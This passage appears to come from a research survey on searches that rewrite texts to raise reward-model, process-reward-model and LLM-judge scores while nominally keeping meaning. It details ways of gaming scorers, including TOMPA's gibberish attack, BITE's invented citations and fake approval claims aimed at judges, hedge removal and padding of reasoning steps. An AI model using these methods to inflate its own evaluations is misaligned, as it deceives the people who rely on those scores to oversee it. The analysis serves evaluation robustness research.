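In mathematics, a program can check the final answer. Shihab and colleagues compare answers using SymPy, an algebra library that treats ½ and 0.5 as equal. The program failed to extract an answer from 2.4% of chains, which people labelled by hand. If the original solution is wrong, the search should compare the rewrite's answer with that wrong answer. Otherwise a rewrite could swap one wrong answer for another and still pass.

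An answer check ignores the steps that lead to the answer, and those steps are what a process reward model scores. Shihab and colleagues asked three graduate researchers to judge 500 altered chains without knowing the type of edit or the PRM scores. The annotators checked both the final answer and the reasoning:

| Edit | Answer preserved | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps inserted | 99.2% | 96.4% |
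| Steps reordered | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confidence markers added (such as "clearly") | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The annotators agreed substantially (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Reordering did the most harm because a step can end up before the result it relies on. The program that shuffled the steps was designed to preserve these dependencies but sometimes failed. If every chain with a changed answer also had broken reasoning, an exact answer check would have missed about half of the broken reordered chains and about three quarters of the broken chains with inserted steps. A PRM may be right to give such a chain a lower score.

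Before measuring the effect on scores, Shihab and colleagues removed the chains that annotators had found invalid. Their edits followed fixed templates, and they did not search for the highest-scoring versions. The error rates in the table are therefore what a careful designer can expect before selecting versions by score.

### Thresholds and penalties

There are two ways to use a similarity measure in a search. A hard threshold rejects every candidate below $\tau$, whatever its score. A penalty instead makes similarity part of the objective:

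$$\max_{y'} \; S(x,y') + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,y').$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts relative to the reward model score. With $\lambda = 10$, a fall in similarity from 0.98 to 0.88 subtracts one point, so the search will accept it if the score rises by two. A preference reward model has no fixed maximum score, so a large enough gain can outweigh any loss of meaning. Because reward models score on different scales, the same $\lambda$ may be strict for one and negligible for another.

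A penalty has an advantage over a threshold, which treats all passing candidates alike. With $\tau = 0.85$, a rewrite at 0.86 is as acceptable as one at 0.99, so nothing keeps the search close to the original if moving away raises the score. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, an attack on systems that automatically improve users' prompts, deliberately moves further from the original when the similarity is above its threshold, by picking less likely replacement words.

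A search can combine the two, using a hard threshold to decide which candidates are valid and a small similarity bonus to choose between those with nearly equal scores. Tests with a yes-or-no result, such as an exact answer check, work naturally as hard constraints. But neither approach corrects a bad similarity measure. If the negated sentence has a higher similarity than the harmless edit, a penalty will favour the negation too.

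### Why search makes filter errors worse

Suppose that 160 rewrites pass the filter and that 8 of them, or 5%, have changed the meaning. A rewrite picked at random has a 5% chance of being one of those 8. The risk may be higher for a search, because it picks the rewrite with the highest score, and changes of meaning may move the score more than changes of wording do. For example, removing a caveat or turning "may" into "will" changes what the text claims, and the score may rise or fall sharply as a result.

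In an invented example, the score gains of faithful and unfaithful rewrites both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. The unfaithful rewrites don't score higher on average, but because their gains vary more, one of the eight will have the largest gain about 80% of the time. With equal spreads, the figure would be 5%. So even when about 95% of the rewrites that pass a filter are faithful, most of the search's final results can still be invalid.

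The winner therefore tends to be a text that the scorer overrates and the filter wrongly accepts despite a change in meaning. This can happen even without any information about the filter, because the search chooses only among candidates that passed it.

A search aimed at the filter can quickly find damaging edits that it misses. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for such edits that BERTScore would hardly penalise. Many of the edits it found changed a number, a date or a pronoun, or swapped "a" and "an". Scores from several other metrics fell sharply on the same texts, which is a reason to combine different kinds of filter. It is also a reason to keep one filter out of the search and use it only to check the final rewrites, since the search will not have selected for that filter's mistakes.

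Chen and Besenk's results on classifiers show how many apparent successes can be invalid. When they deleted the word that most influenced a film-review classifier, its answer changed in 17.6% of cases. The entailment and perplexity filters reduced that to 1.7%. The most influential word in a review often carries the opinion, so deleting it can change the correct label. The share of false successes depends on the task as well as the edit. For a similar model that sorted software issues into bugs, enhancements and questions, the filters reduced the rate only from 4.0% to 2.4%.

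### Drift over several edits

A filter that compares each candidate only with its parent lets the meaning drift. A rewrite might go from "some studies suggest" to "studies suggest", then to "studies show", and finally to "research has proved". Each version is close to the one before it, but the last makes a much stronger claim than the first.

With cosine similarity, it is possible to calculate how far this can go. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If each candidate only has to be that close to its parent, four rounds of edits can turn the vector by up to 73 degrees, which leaves a similarity of just 0.30 with the original. In general, a filter that compares each text with its parent guarantees only

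$$\mathrm{sim}(y, y_d) \ge \cos(d \arccos \tau)$$

after $d$ rounds, as long as the total angle is at most 180 degrees. Most edits don't all push in the same direction, so this is the worst case, but a search for high scores may well keep making the same kind of change if it keeps working. Comparing every candidate with the original keeps the limit at $\tau$ at any search depth.

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* applies the same principle within a text. It edits from left to right, and at the end of each clause it compares everything written so far with the corresponding part of the original, so that deviations don't accumulate unnoticed. The comparison still misses any change the filter can't detect, such as replacing "suggest" with "prove" if the embedding model doesn't distinguish the two words.

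### Thresholds set by human judgement

Researchers working on text classifiers encountered these problems well before reward models were widely used. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, two attacks that replace words with synonyms and had high reported success rates. The genetic algorithm combines and mutates many candidates. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Each new word may be loosely related to the one it replaced, but the resulting phrase is nonsense rather than praise.

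Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, because readers may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed.

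They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler, and added a grammar checker. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the minimum between whole sentences became 0.98. Average ratings on the three datasets that people rated rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. Across five datasets, TextFooler's success rate against BERT classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

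Most of that fall came from the limit on individual words. On short film reviews, the strict version succeeded 10.6% of the time. Without the word limit it succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

The filter also affected the success rate far more than the search method did. With the original thresholds, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of these reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict thresholds, they succeeded on 12.0% and 10.6%, a small difference given that the genetic algorithm used about 4,400 queries per text and the greedy search used 27. A comparison of two search methods therefore means little if one has a looser filter.

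Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict thresholds also reject faithful rewrites. In the grant example, a threshold of 0.98 would reject "may very well be available" and accept "may not be available". That example uses a different embedding model, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but it shows that even a high threshold can accept a rewrite that reverses the meaning. TextFooler largely avoids this error because it only swaps words and can't insert a "not", but a language model that rewrites whole sentences can. A threshold calibrated for one rewrite operator therefore needs to be checked again for another.

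*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a more direct correction, in which people check a sample of the successful rewrites and only those that kept the meaning count toward a "real" success rate. This is expensive, but it measures the errors that remain in the rewrites the search selects. These results all concern classifiers, so they don't show how much score gains on a preference reward model would shrink under the same check. They show only that a gain reported without such a check is hard to interpret.

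### What happens without the constraint

TOMPA, the attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, produces the kind of text that a meaning filter would reject. It doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original text. It trains a language model as the attacker, using reinforcement learning instead of beam search.

TOMPA converts the token numbers in the attacker's response into different text before scoring. One version decodes the numbers with another model's vocabulary, and the other applies a fixed random shuffle to the attacker's own vocabulary. Both turn ordinary sentences into gibberish, and the attacker learns which gibberish scores well. TOMPA also removes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the attacker is free to move away from its original writing style.

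The target was a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. GPT-5's answers to the test prompts averaged 17.5 points. TOMPA's output averaged 33.6 with the borrowed vocabulary and 43.8 with the shuffled one. With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The text consisted of repeated fragments of code and scraps of several languages.

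Sequences of randomly chosen tokens don't have this effect. They scored −3.4 on average, and none beat the reference answer. Before training, the shuffled attacker's output averaged about −18. High-scoring outputs are rare, and the attacker had to learn to produce them from eight scored responses for each of 10,000 training prompts, or 80,000 calls to the reward model in a single pass. A beam search with a budget of a few hundred queries might never find them, even without a filter.

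The responses also had to be long to score highly. With the borrowed vocabulary, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, well below GPT-5's average, while those at the full 2,048 tokens averaged over 30. Almost any of the filters above should reject such text, because it shares no recognisable meaning with a sensible answer and any language model would assign it a low probability, but a fluent sentence with one changed number is much harder to catch.

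## Which kinds of rewrite raise the score?

A beam search can only return texts that its rewrite operators can produce. If every operator swaps one word for a synonym, the search can't move the answer to the first sentence, even if that would raise the score by two points. The operators also determine which changes of meaning the filter has to catch.

Operators can be sorted by what they change. Some edit characters or words, some rephrase whole sentences, and others alter the tone, the layout, the length or the steps of an argument. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), a study of AI agents that answer reworded questions, measured how much text such edits change. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), paraphrases had an average edit distance of 0.48, reordered clauses 0.28, synonym swaps 0.26 and new formatting 0.08. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it preserves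 meaning, since inserting "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse what a sentence says.

### Characters and words

The smallest rewrites change single characters. Wu and colleagues swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and replace Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same on screen. People can still read the text, and its meaning rarely changes, but the reward model receives different tokens. Typos make the writing worse, so a lower score may be fair, and a search is more likely to raise the score by correcting typos than by adding them.

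Synonym swaps let the search find which words a scorer favours. Each swap changes little, so a large change takes many rounds, and a near-synonym can strengthen or weaken a claim. Deleting words is more likely to change the meaning. Wu and colleagues delete a word at random and accept the result if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7, but a sentence could easily meet that threshold after losing its "not".

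### Whole-sentence paraphrase

A language model that rephrases whole sentences can produce structures that no series of word swaps would. It also changes many things at once, which makes any error harder to trace. Wu and colleagues tested paraphrases on a preference reward model that they had trained in the standard way. Its ranking accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 5.0 percentage points under paraphrase and by 15.9 under their other transformations. On reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 4.9 and 21.9 points respectively, but on safety questions, paraphrase lowered accuracy slightly more than the other transformations did.

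In Zhang and Guo's study, by contrast, paraphrases and synonym swaps changed an agent's answer more often than reordering, formatting and irrelevant sentences did, by about 20 percentage points among edits of similar size. That result concerns agents reading questions, so it doesn't carry over to scorers. Wu and colleagues' comparison is also limited, because some of their non-paraphrase transformations were designed to confuse a reward model. Neither study gives a good reason to leave paraphrase out of a search or to rely on it alone.

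Language models also make changes nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) took a film review full of typos that began "It wsa great to see" and asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the typos. The score from a preference reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the original opening, without the typos, the score stayed at −5.6. The gain therefore came from the corrected spelling, but someone comparing only the first two versions would attribute it to the first letter.

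Their remedy is to rewrite twice and compare the first rewrite with the second. This cancels the effect of the unrequested corrections if the language model makes the same kinds of correction in both directions and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of the requested change. The second rewrite is useful for finding out which operator caused a gain, but it isn't needed if the only goal is a high score.

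The choice of paraphrasing model may matter too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference reward models and found that scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. A search could therefore treat paraphrasing with Llama and paraphrasing with Qwen as separate operators.

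### Tone and confidence

Operators in this group make a text more cheerful, more formal or more certain. The evidence is clearest for certainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

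Removing hedges seems to work better than adding emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model's average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with strengtheners (words that express certainty) and −1.86 for hedged statements. If the same differences held within a single answer, deleting a hedge would raise the score by almost six points, while adding "certainly" to a plain statement would lower it by about three. Shihab and colleagues tested process reward models and found that adding phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" raised the score by more than a tenth for between 3% and 14% of chains, depending on the model.

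Deleting a hedge changes what the text claims. An entailment test might catch that, but an exact answer check never would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers a wider group of features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Preference models favoured the response with an exaggerated version of the feature in more than 60% of cases, and disagreed with human preferences in about 40%. Rewrites that add vagueness usually drop specific claims, so a strict semantic filter should reject most of them.

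### Layout

Layout rewrites add headings, bullet points, bold type or paragraph breaks. They are the least likely to change the meaning, because the words can stay the same, but they can still affect the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks among five style features that reward models exploit.

Formatting changes can still alter meaning. A numbered list can suggest a ranking that the original didn't contain, and turning prose into key-value pairs can lose an "unless" or a "because". In computer code, Wu and colleagues add the comment "# good" after each line of the worse program and "# bad" after each line of the better one. The programs run as before, but the comments add claims about quality that the originals didn't contain.

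### Length

Whether expanding or shortening an answer raises its score depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored the correct solution above a wrong one more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

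Scores from one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length across ordinary responses to varied prompts (a rank correlation of 0.27). But longer responses often contain more content, whereas expanding a solution only adds words. Reber and colleagues similarly found that length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models when they rewrote responses to be longer or shorter than when they compared long responses with short ones.

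A search over rewrites of one answer should therefore be able to lengthen or shorten it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content, and a shortening operator can do the same.

### Order and number of steps

Chains of reasoning allow two more kinds of edit, which are mainly useful against PRMs. Shihab and colleagues report that reordering steps raised the score by more than a tenth for 33% of chains with Math-Shepherd but for only 1% with a PRM from RLHFlow. Reordering also broke the reasoning more often than any other edit in their human checks.

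The other edit adds steps, and simple algebra shows when this padding works. Suppose a chain has $k$ steps with a mean score of $r$, and the searcher appends $m$ steps with a mean score of $u$. The step scores used to add up to $kr$ and now add up to $kr + mu$. If the PRM combines them by taking the mean, the score changes by

$$\frac{kr + mu}{k+m} - r = \frac{m(u-r)}{k+m}.$$

Adding steps raises the score only if the new steps score above the old average. More padding brings the combined score closer to $u$ but never past it.

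If the PRM uses the minimum instead, the new score is the lower of the old minimum and the lowest score among the added steps, so it can't be higher than before. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) states both results and also reports padding that raised scores from real PRMs.

A chain of four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 has a mean of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.3. Appending four restatements that score 0.95 each raises the mean by $4 \times 0.25 / 8 = 0.125$, to 0.825. Twelve restatements would bring it to about 0.89, but the minimum stays at 0.3 however many the searcher adds. Rewriting the third step so that it scores 0.6 doubles the minimum but adds only 0.075 to the mean. A search against a PRM that takes the minimum should therefore focus its queries on the lowest-scoring step, if it can see the step scores.

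The derivation assumes that the original steps keep their scores. This is reasonable when the new steps come at the end, because a PRM typically scores each step from the question and the steps up to that point. A step inserted in the middle can change the scores of the steps after it, so it could raise the minimum score.

The formula also helps explain why inserting restatements slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score. The inserted steps must have scored a little below the rest on average, though on some chains they scored higher and the total rose. *CoLD* (2025) attributes the length bias of PRMs partly to redundant phrasing and verbose transitions within a step, so a search may also be able to raise $r$ by making steps wordier, without adding any.

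### When a larger set of operators helps

A larger set of edit operators helps if the operators have different effects. In an invented example, each operator's gain on a given text follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. If all the operators produce the same gain on any given text, trying eight is no better than trying one. If their gains are independent, the average gain from the best operator rises with the size of the set, but by less with each doubling: it is 0.51 for four operators, 0.71 for eight and 0.88 for sixteen.

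An operator can also be useful because it combines well with others, even if it adds only 0.2 points to the gains from other edits. Some operators interfere with each other. For example, there is little point in adding headings or italics to an answer that has already been rewritten as a block of JSON (a structured data format).

If the search applies every operator once to each kept text, the branching factor equals the number of operators. With a beam width of 5, four operators and seven rounds take at most 125 queries. Eight operators take almost as many (129) in only four rounds. Doubling the number of operators therefore leaves time for three fewer rounds, so the new operators have to raise the score by more than three further edits with the old ones would.

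*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that different operators would have different effects on preference reward models. Its method adjusts reward models to depend less on features such as length and confidence, and selects which features to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, correcting the most influential feature raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points. Correcting several features raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The reward models evidently depended on more than one feature, but the first correction brought most of the benefit.

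Any fixed list of operators will miss some rewrites that raise the score. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* used an automated search to show that a leading Skywork reward model often gives higher scores to responses with made-up content. An operator that is free to add detail might therefore raise the score by making things up, though a semantic filter should stop a search from exploiting this.

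### BITE: eight edits and a bandit

The most complete test of a varied operator set is BITE, the method that Yang and colleagues used against LLM judges. Its eight edits come from earlier research on what such judges favour. A small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, carries them out. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate how well each type of edit preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1:

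| Edit | Instruction to the language model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | add redundant sentences without new facts | 1.000 |
| JSON | turn the answer into a Python dictionary | 1.000 |
| Markdown | apply one or two kinds of formatting | 0.991 |
| Emoji | add an emoji | 0.986 |
| Distraction | work in an irrelevant piece of information | 0.950 |
| Bandwagon | add a claim that other people approve of the answer | 0.940 |
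| Sentiment | adopt a strongly cheerful tone | 0.887 |
| Authority | append an invented book citation | 0.717 |

BITE keeps a pool of up to three answers. In each of 25 rounds, it picks one at random, applies one edit, has the judge score the result and adds it to the pool. If the pool then holds four answers, BITE drops the lowest-scoring one. This resembles a beam search with a width of 3, except that each round tries one edit on one answer instead of every edit on every answer.

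A contextual bandit chooses the edit. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs, and have to balance trying new options against repeating good ones. A contextual bandit also takes the current situation into account. In BITE this is a vector $x$ that represents the question and the current answer, and the payoff is the change in score, $g$. The algorithm, LinUCB, picks the edit $b$ with the highest value of

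$$x^\top \hat\theta_b + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1} x}.$$

The first term is the predicted gain, which LinUCB estimates by linear regression on the rounds that used edit $b$. The matrix $A_b$ is the identity plus the sum of $xx^\top$ over those rounds, and $\hat\theta_b$ is $A_b^{-1}$ times the sum of $gx$. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by the constant $\alpha$, that shrinks as LinUCB tries the edit in similar situations.

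The formula becomes much simpler if $x$ is the same vector of length 1 in every round. This isn't far from the truth, because all the texts in one search are versions of one answer. An edit that has been used $n$ times, with an average gain of $\bar g$, then has the value

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar g + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an untried edit has a value of 1. An edit with an average gain of 0.4 over three tries has a value of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so LinUCB picks the untried edit. If the tried edit's average gain had been 0.8, its value would have been 1.1 and LinUCB would have picked it again.

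### Results, and what produced them

Yang and colleagues ran BITE on questions from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with five judges. The average gains were 2.01 with Qwen3-235B, 1.91 with DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.36 with o3-mini and 1.35 with Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's abstract describes gains of one to two points on a 9-point scale, but these averages seem to mix 9-point grades with pairwise verdicts, which use shorter scales. In a separate test with Qwen3 as the judge, the gains were 2.69 for grades and 1.42 for verdicts, which average close to 2.01. The gains in grades alone were therefore probably larger than the reported averages.

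BITE also outperformed eight other attacks, including hidden instructions to the judge and methods for getting past chatbots' safety rules. PAIR, one of the latter, came closest, gaining 1.86 with DeepSeek-R1.

Three simpler procedures help to show where the gains come from. One asks a language model for a single general rewrite that improves fluency and clarity. Another repeats that rewrite for 25 rounds, using the same pool as BITE. The third uses BITE's eight edits but picks among them at random. The table gives the average gain on the 9-point scale, with fact-based questions separated from open-ended ones:

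| Procedure | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rewrite | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated general rewrites | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random choice of edit | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

Replacing the general rewrite with edits chosen at random from a set of eight added about 0.7 points on average. Learning which edit to use added about 0.09 more. The pattern was similar when the final answers were compared directly across all the judges and datasets: BITE's answers scored 0.393 higher than those from repeated rewriting, but only 0.105 higher than those from random edits.

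Variety didn't help everywhere. On factual Arena-Hard questions with pairwise verdicts, repeated rewriting scored slightly higher than random edits (1.33 against 1.30). In the trial on reviews of research papers, both scored 7.53 with o3-mini as the judge, but random edits scored higher with DeepSeek-R1 (7.31 against 6.84).

It isn't surprising that learning helped little, since the published algorithm starts from nothing with each new question, and 25 rounds allow only about three tries per edit. The 9-point grades also left little room for improvement, because BITE's final answers averaged about 8.5. But learning added just as little in the pairwise comparisons, where results were further from the maximum. A bandit that kept what it learned from one question to the next might do better.

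The benefit of variety is harder to interpret because three of the edits add content that doesn't follow from the original answer. The authority edit invents a source, and the distraction edit adds irrelevant information. The bandwagon edit adds a false claim, such as that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer full marks, which is closer to an instruction to the judge than to a change of style. A two-way entailment test should reject all three edits, although GPT-5 gave two of them similarity scores of about 0.95. If a final answer were produced by three randomly chosen edits, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was of these three types. The experiments don't include a version restricted to the other five edits, so they can't show how much variety helps when every edit has to be faithful.

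### What the judges favour

Yang and colleagues measured 18 style features, including the number of tokens, italic phrases and special characters. For each judge, they used linear regression to relate changes in these features to changes in score.

Some preferences varied by judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. This fits the finding that rewrites tuned to one judge often failed with another. Two features, length and italics, were associated with higher scores from all five judges.

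The result for length is weaker evidence than it looks. The authority, bandwagon and distraction edits also make the answer longer, so the regression's estimate for length may include some of the effect of a fake endorsement. Answers from later rounds also tend to be longer, because they have been edited more, and to score higher, because the pool keeps the best answers. Subtracting the estimated effect of length and other simple features barely reduced BITE's scores, which suggests that length was not the main source of the gains. None of the eight edits is meant to shorten the answer, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a judge that preferred shorter answers.

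A longer rewrite preserves meaning only if the original entails everything the rewrite adds. The verbosity edit forbids new facts, and GPT-5 gave it a perfect similarity score. But the paper's example of a verbose answer replaces "Paris" with a sentence that also calls the city a major European city and a global centre for art. Both additions are true, but neither follows from the original, and false ones would have been just as easy to add. A filter can catch such additions by checking each new sentence separately and rejecting the rewrite if the original doesn't entail that sentence. Sentences that pass this check only repeat the original, so they keep its meaning but make the answer slower to read.

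## How do beam width, depth and query budget affect the gain?

If the search generates ten candidates from each text it keeps, 161 queries allow four rounds of a beam search that keeps five texts, or sixteen rounds of a greedy search that keeps one. Which search raises the score more depends on what the gain consists of and how the effects of different edits combine.

### The gain as selected error

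Split the score of a rewrite into two parts:

$$S(x,y') = q(y') + e(y').$$

Here $q$ is the rewrite's quality on the scorer's scale, and $e$ is the error, meaning everything in the score that quality doesn't explain. A reward model's error might include a bonus for italics. An LLM judge's error also includes random variation between runs. If every rewrite is exactly as good as the original, quality cancels out and the score gain is entirely a difference in error, $e(y') - e(y)$. The search then returns the rewrite with the largest error.

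Suppose the errors of $n$ rewrites are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the original's error is also zero on average. The expected gain is then $\sigma M_n$, where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. There is no simple exact formula for $M_n$, so statisticians compute it numerically. *Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (1999) plots how the distribution of the maximum moves as $n$ grows from one to a million. A common shortcut is $M_n \approx \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which overstates the maximum, especially when $n$ is small:

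| Rewrites | Expected maximum | Shortcut | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |

The first ten rewrites are worth 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the 900 after that add only 0.73.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, but the maximum depends mostly on the upper tail, which some evidence suggests is close to normal. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small language model complete each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times, and scored the results with a Skywork preference reward model. The full distributions were irregular, but the top fifth of the scores closely fitted the tail of a normal distribution ($R^2$ of 0.996 and 0.999). These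 separately generated answers differed in quality as well as in the reward model's error, so rewrites of a single answer may behave differently.

The calculation also assumes that the original's error is zero on average. This assumption fails if the searcher chooses texts because they scored badly. Some of those texts will have scored badly by chance, so even a random rewrite will score higher on average.

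### Related rewrites count for less

Rewrites of one text share most of their words, so their errors are related. Suppose every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then consists of a part common to all the rewrites, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Choosing between rewrites can exploit only the private part, so the expected gain falls to

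$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; M_n.$$

If the rewrites' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half as large as it would be if they were independent. A hundred rewrites then give a gain of 1.25 standard deviations, about as much as six independent rewrites, and a thousand give about as much as twelve independent rewrites.

In extreme cases the candidates are identical. In *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) search with a language model that starts from a fully masked text and fills in the words in any order. Their scorers include text classifiers for sentiment and toxicity. When they created branches by sampling repeatedly from the same partial text, most partial texts had only one or two distinct continuations, however many the search requested. They fixed this by choosing one masked position and trying the most likely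 words there, which guarantees that the branches differ.

A search that removes exact duplicates still spends queries on near-duplicates, so 10 paraphrases from 10 different rewrite operators may be more useful than 50 from the same prompt.

### What depth adds

In a hypothetical example, an answer has four paragraphs with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma/2$, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Scoring 40 complete rewrites and keeping the best gives an expected gain of $2.16\sigma$. Rewriting one paragraph at a time, and keeping the best of ten scored versions before moving on, also takes 40 queries but gives an expected gain of $4 \times 1.54 \times \sigma/2 = 3.08\sigma$. Matching that with complete rewrites would take about 600 queries.

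The second searcher has found the best of 10,000 combinations (ten versions of each of four paragraphs) while scoring only 40 texts. More generally, if the text divides into $d$ parts with equal and independent errors, spending $n$ queries evenly over $d$ rounds gives an expected gain of

$$\sqrt{d}\; M_{n/d}\; \sigma.$$

The gain grows with the square root of depth, but it depends on the number of versions per round only through $M$, which grows very slowly. Rounds can still be too small. With 40 queries, eight rounds of five versions give $3.29\sigma$, while twenty rounds of two give $2.52\sigma$.

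The beam width makes no difference in this example, because the best version of each paragraph doesn't depend on the other paragraphs. Keeping several texts helps when edits interact, as B and C did in the earlier worked example. A searcher who expects the effects of edits to add up should therefore use the query budget for depth, and one who expects them to interact should keep a wider beam. The gains from depth are limited, because a judge's 9-point scale has a maximum and a semantic filter that compares each candidate with the original leaves less room for change after every edit.

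A wider beam usually raises the final score, but it can lower it. Yu and colleagues state a theorem that widening the beam never lowers the final score, but a counterexample shows that this doesn't hold for beam search in general. Suppose a greedy search keeps text A, which leads to a text that scores 1.5 in the second round and 2.0 in the third. A search with a width of 2 also keeps text B. If two rewrites of B score 1.7 and 1.6 in the second round, they fill the beam and push out the text that scored 1.5. If the best text they lead to scores 1.8, the wider search ends up 0.2 points lower.

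In experiments by Yu and colleagues, every increase in beam width from 2 to 16 raised scores or left them at their maximum. Raising the branching factor with the beam width fixed at 4 was less reliable and sometimes lowered the final score.

### Is there a maximum useful width?

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use the extreme-value argument to work out when a beam becomes too wide. Their searches build a chain of reasoning step by step to reach a correct final answer.

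At each selection there are $n$ candidate steps. One is correct, and its true quality is $\Delta$ higher than that of the other $n-1$, which are all equally bad. The scorer adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The correct step gets a single error, which is zero on average. The wrong steps get $n-1$ errors, and the highest-scoring wrong step benefits from the largest, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. The correct step has the higher expected score only if $\Delta$ exceeds this amount. Solving for $n$ gives the maximum useful number of candidates:

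$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their experiments, a search with width $k$ generates $k$ continuations of each of the $k$ chains it keeps, so $n = k^2$ and the maximum useful width is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down. That width is 1 if the quality gap equals the standard deviation of the error, 4 if the gap is 2.33 times the standard deviation, and 9 if it is three times the standard deviation. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore justify a much wider search.

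The formula is pessimistic. Dalal and colleagues point out that several candidates may be correct, and that a beam search keeps the top $k$, so a correct step can survive without ranking first. The formula's approximation of the expected maximum is also too high at these sizes. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives $2.33\sigma$ instead of the actual $1.74\sigma$.

If errors are unrelated to quality, the correct step always has a better than $1/n$ chance of scoring highest. Selecting by score therefore still beats choosing a candidate at random beyond $\hat n$, even though the scorer is unreliable there. This is another reason not to read $\hat n$ as the point where searching becomes worse than not searching.

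Dalal and colleagues tested widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using two scorers. One was the PRM Math-Shepherd. The other was perplexity, with more predictable text scoring higher. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Language model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
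| Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
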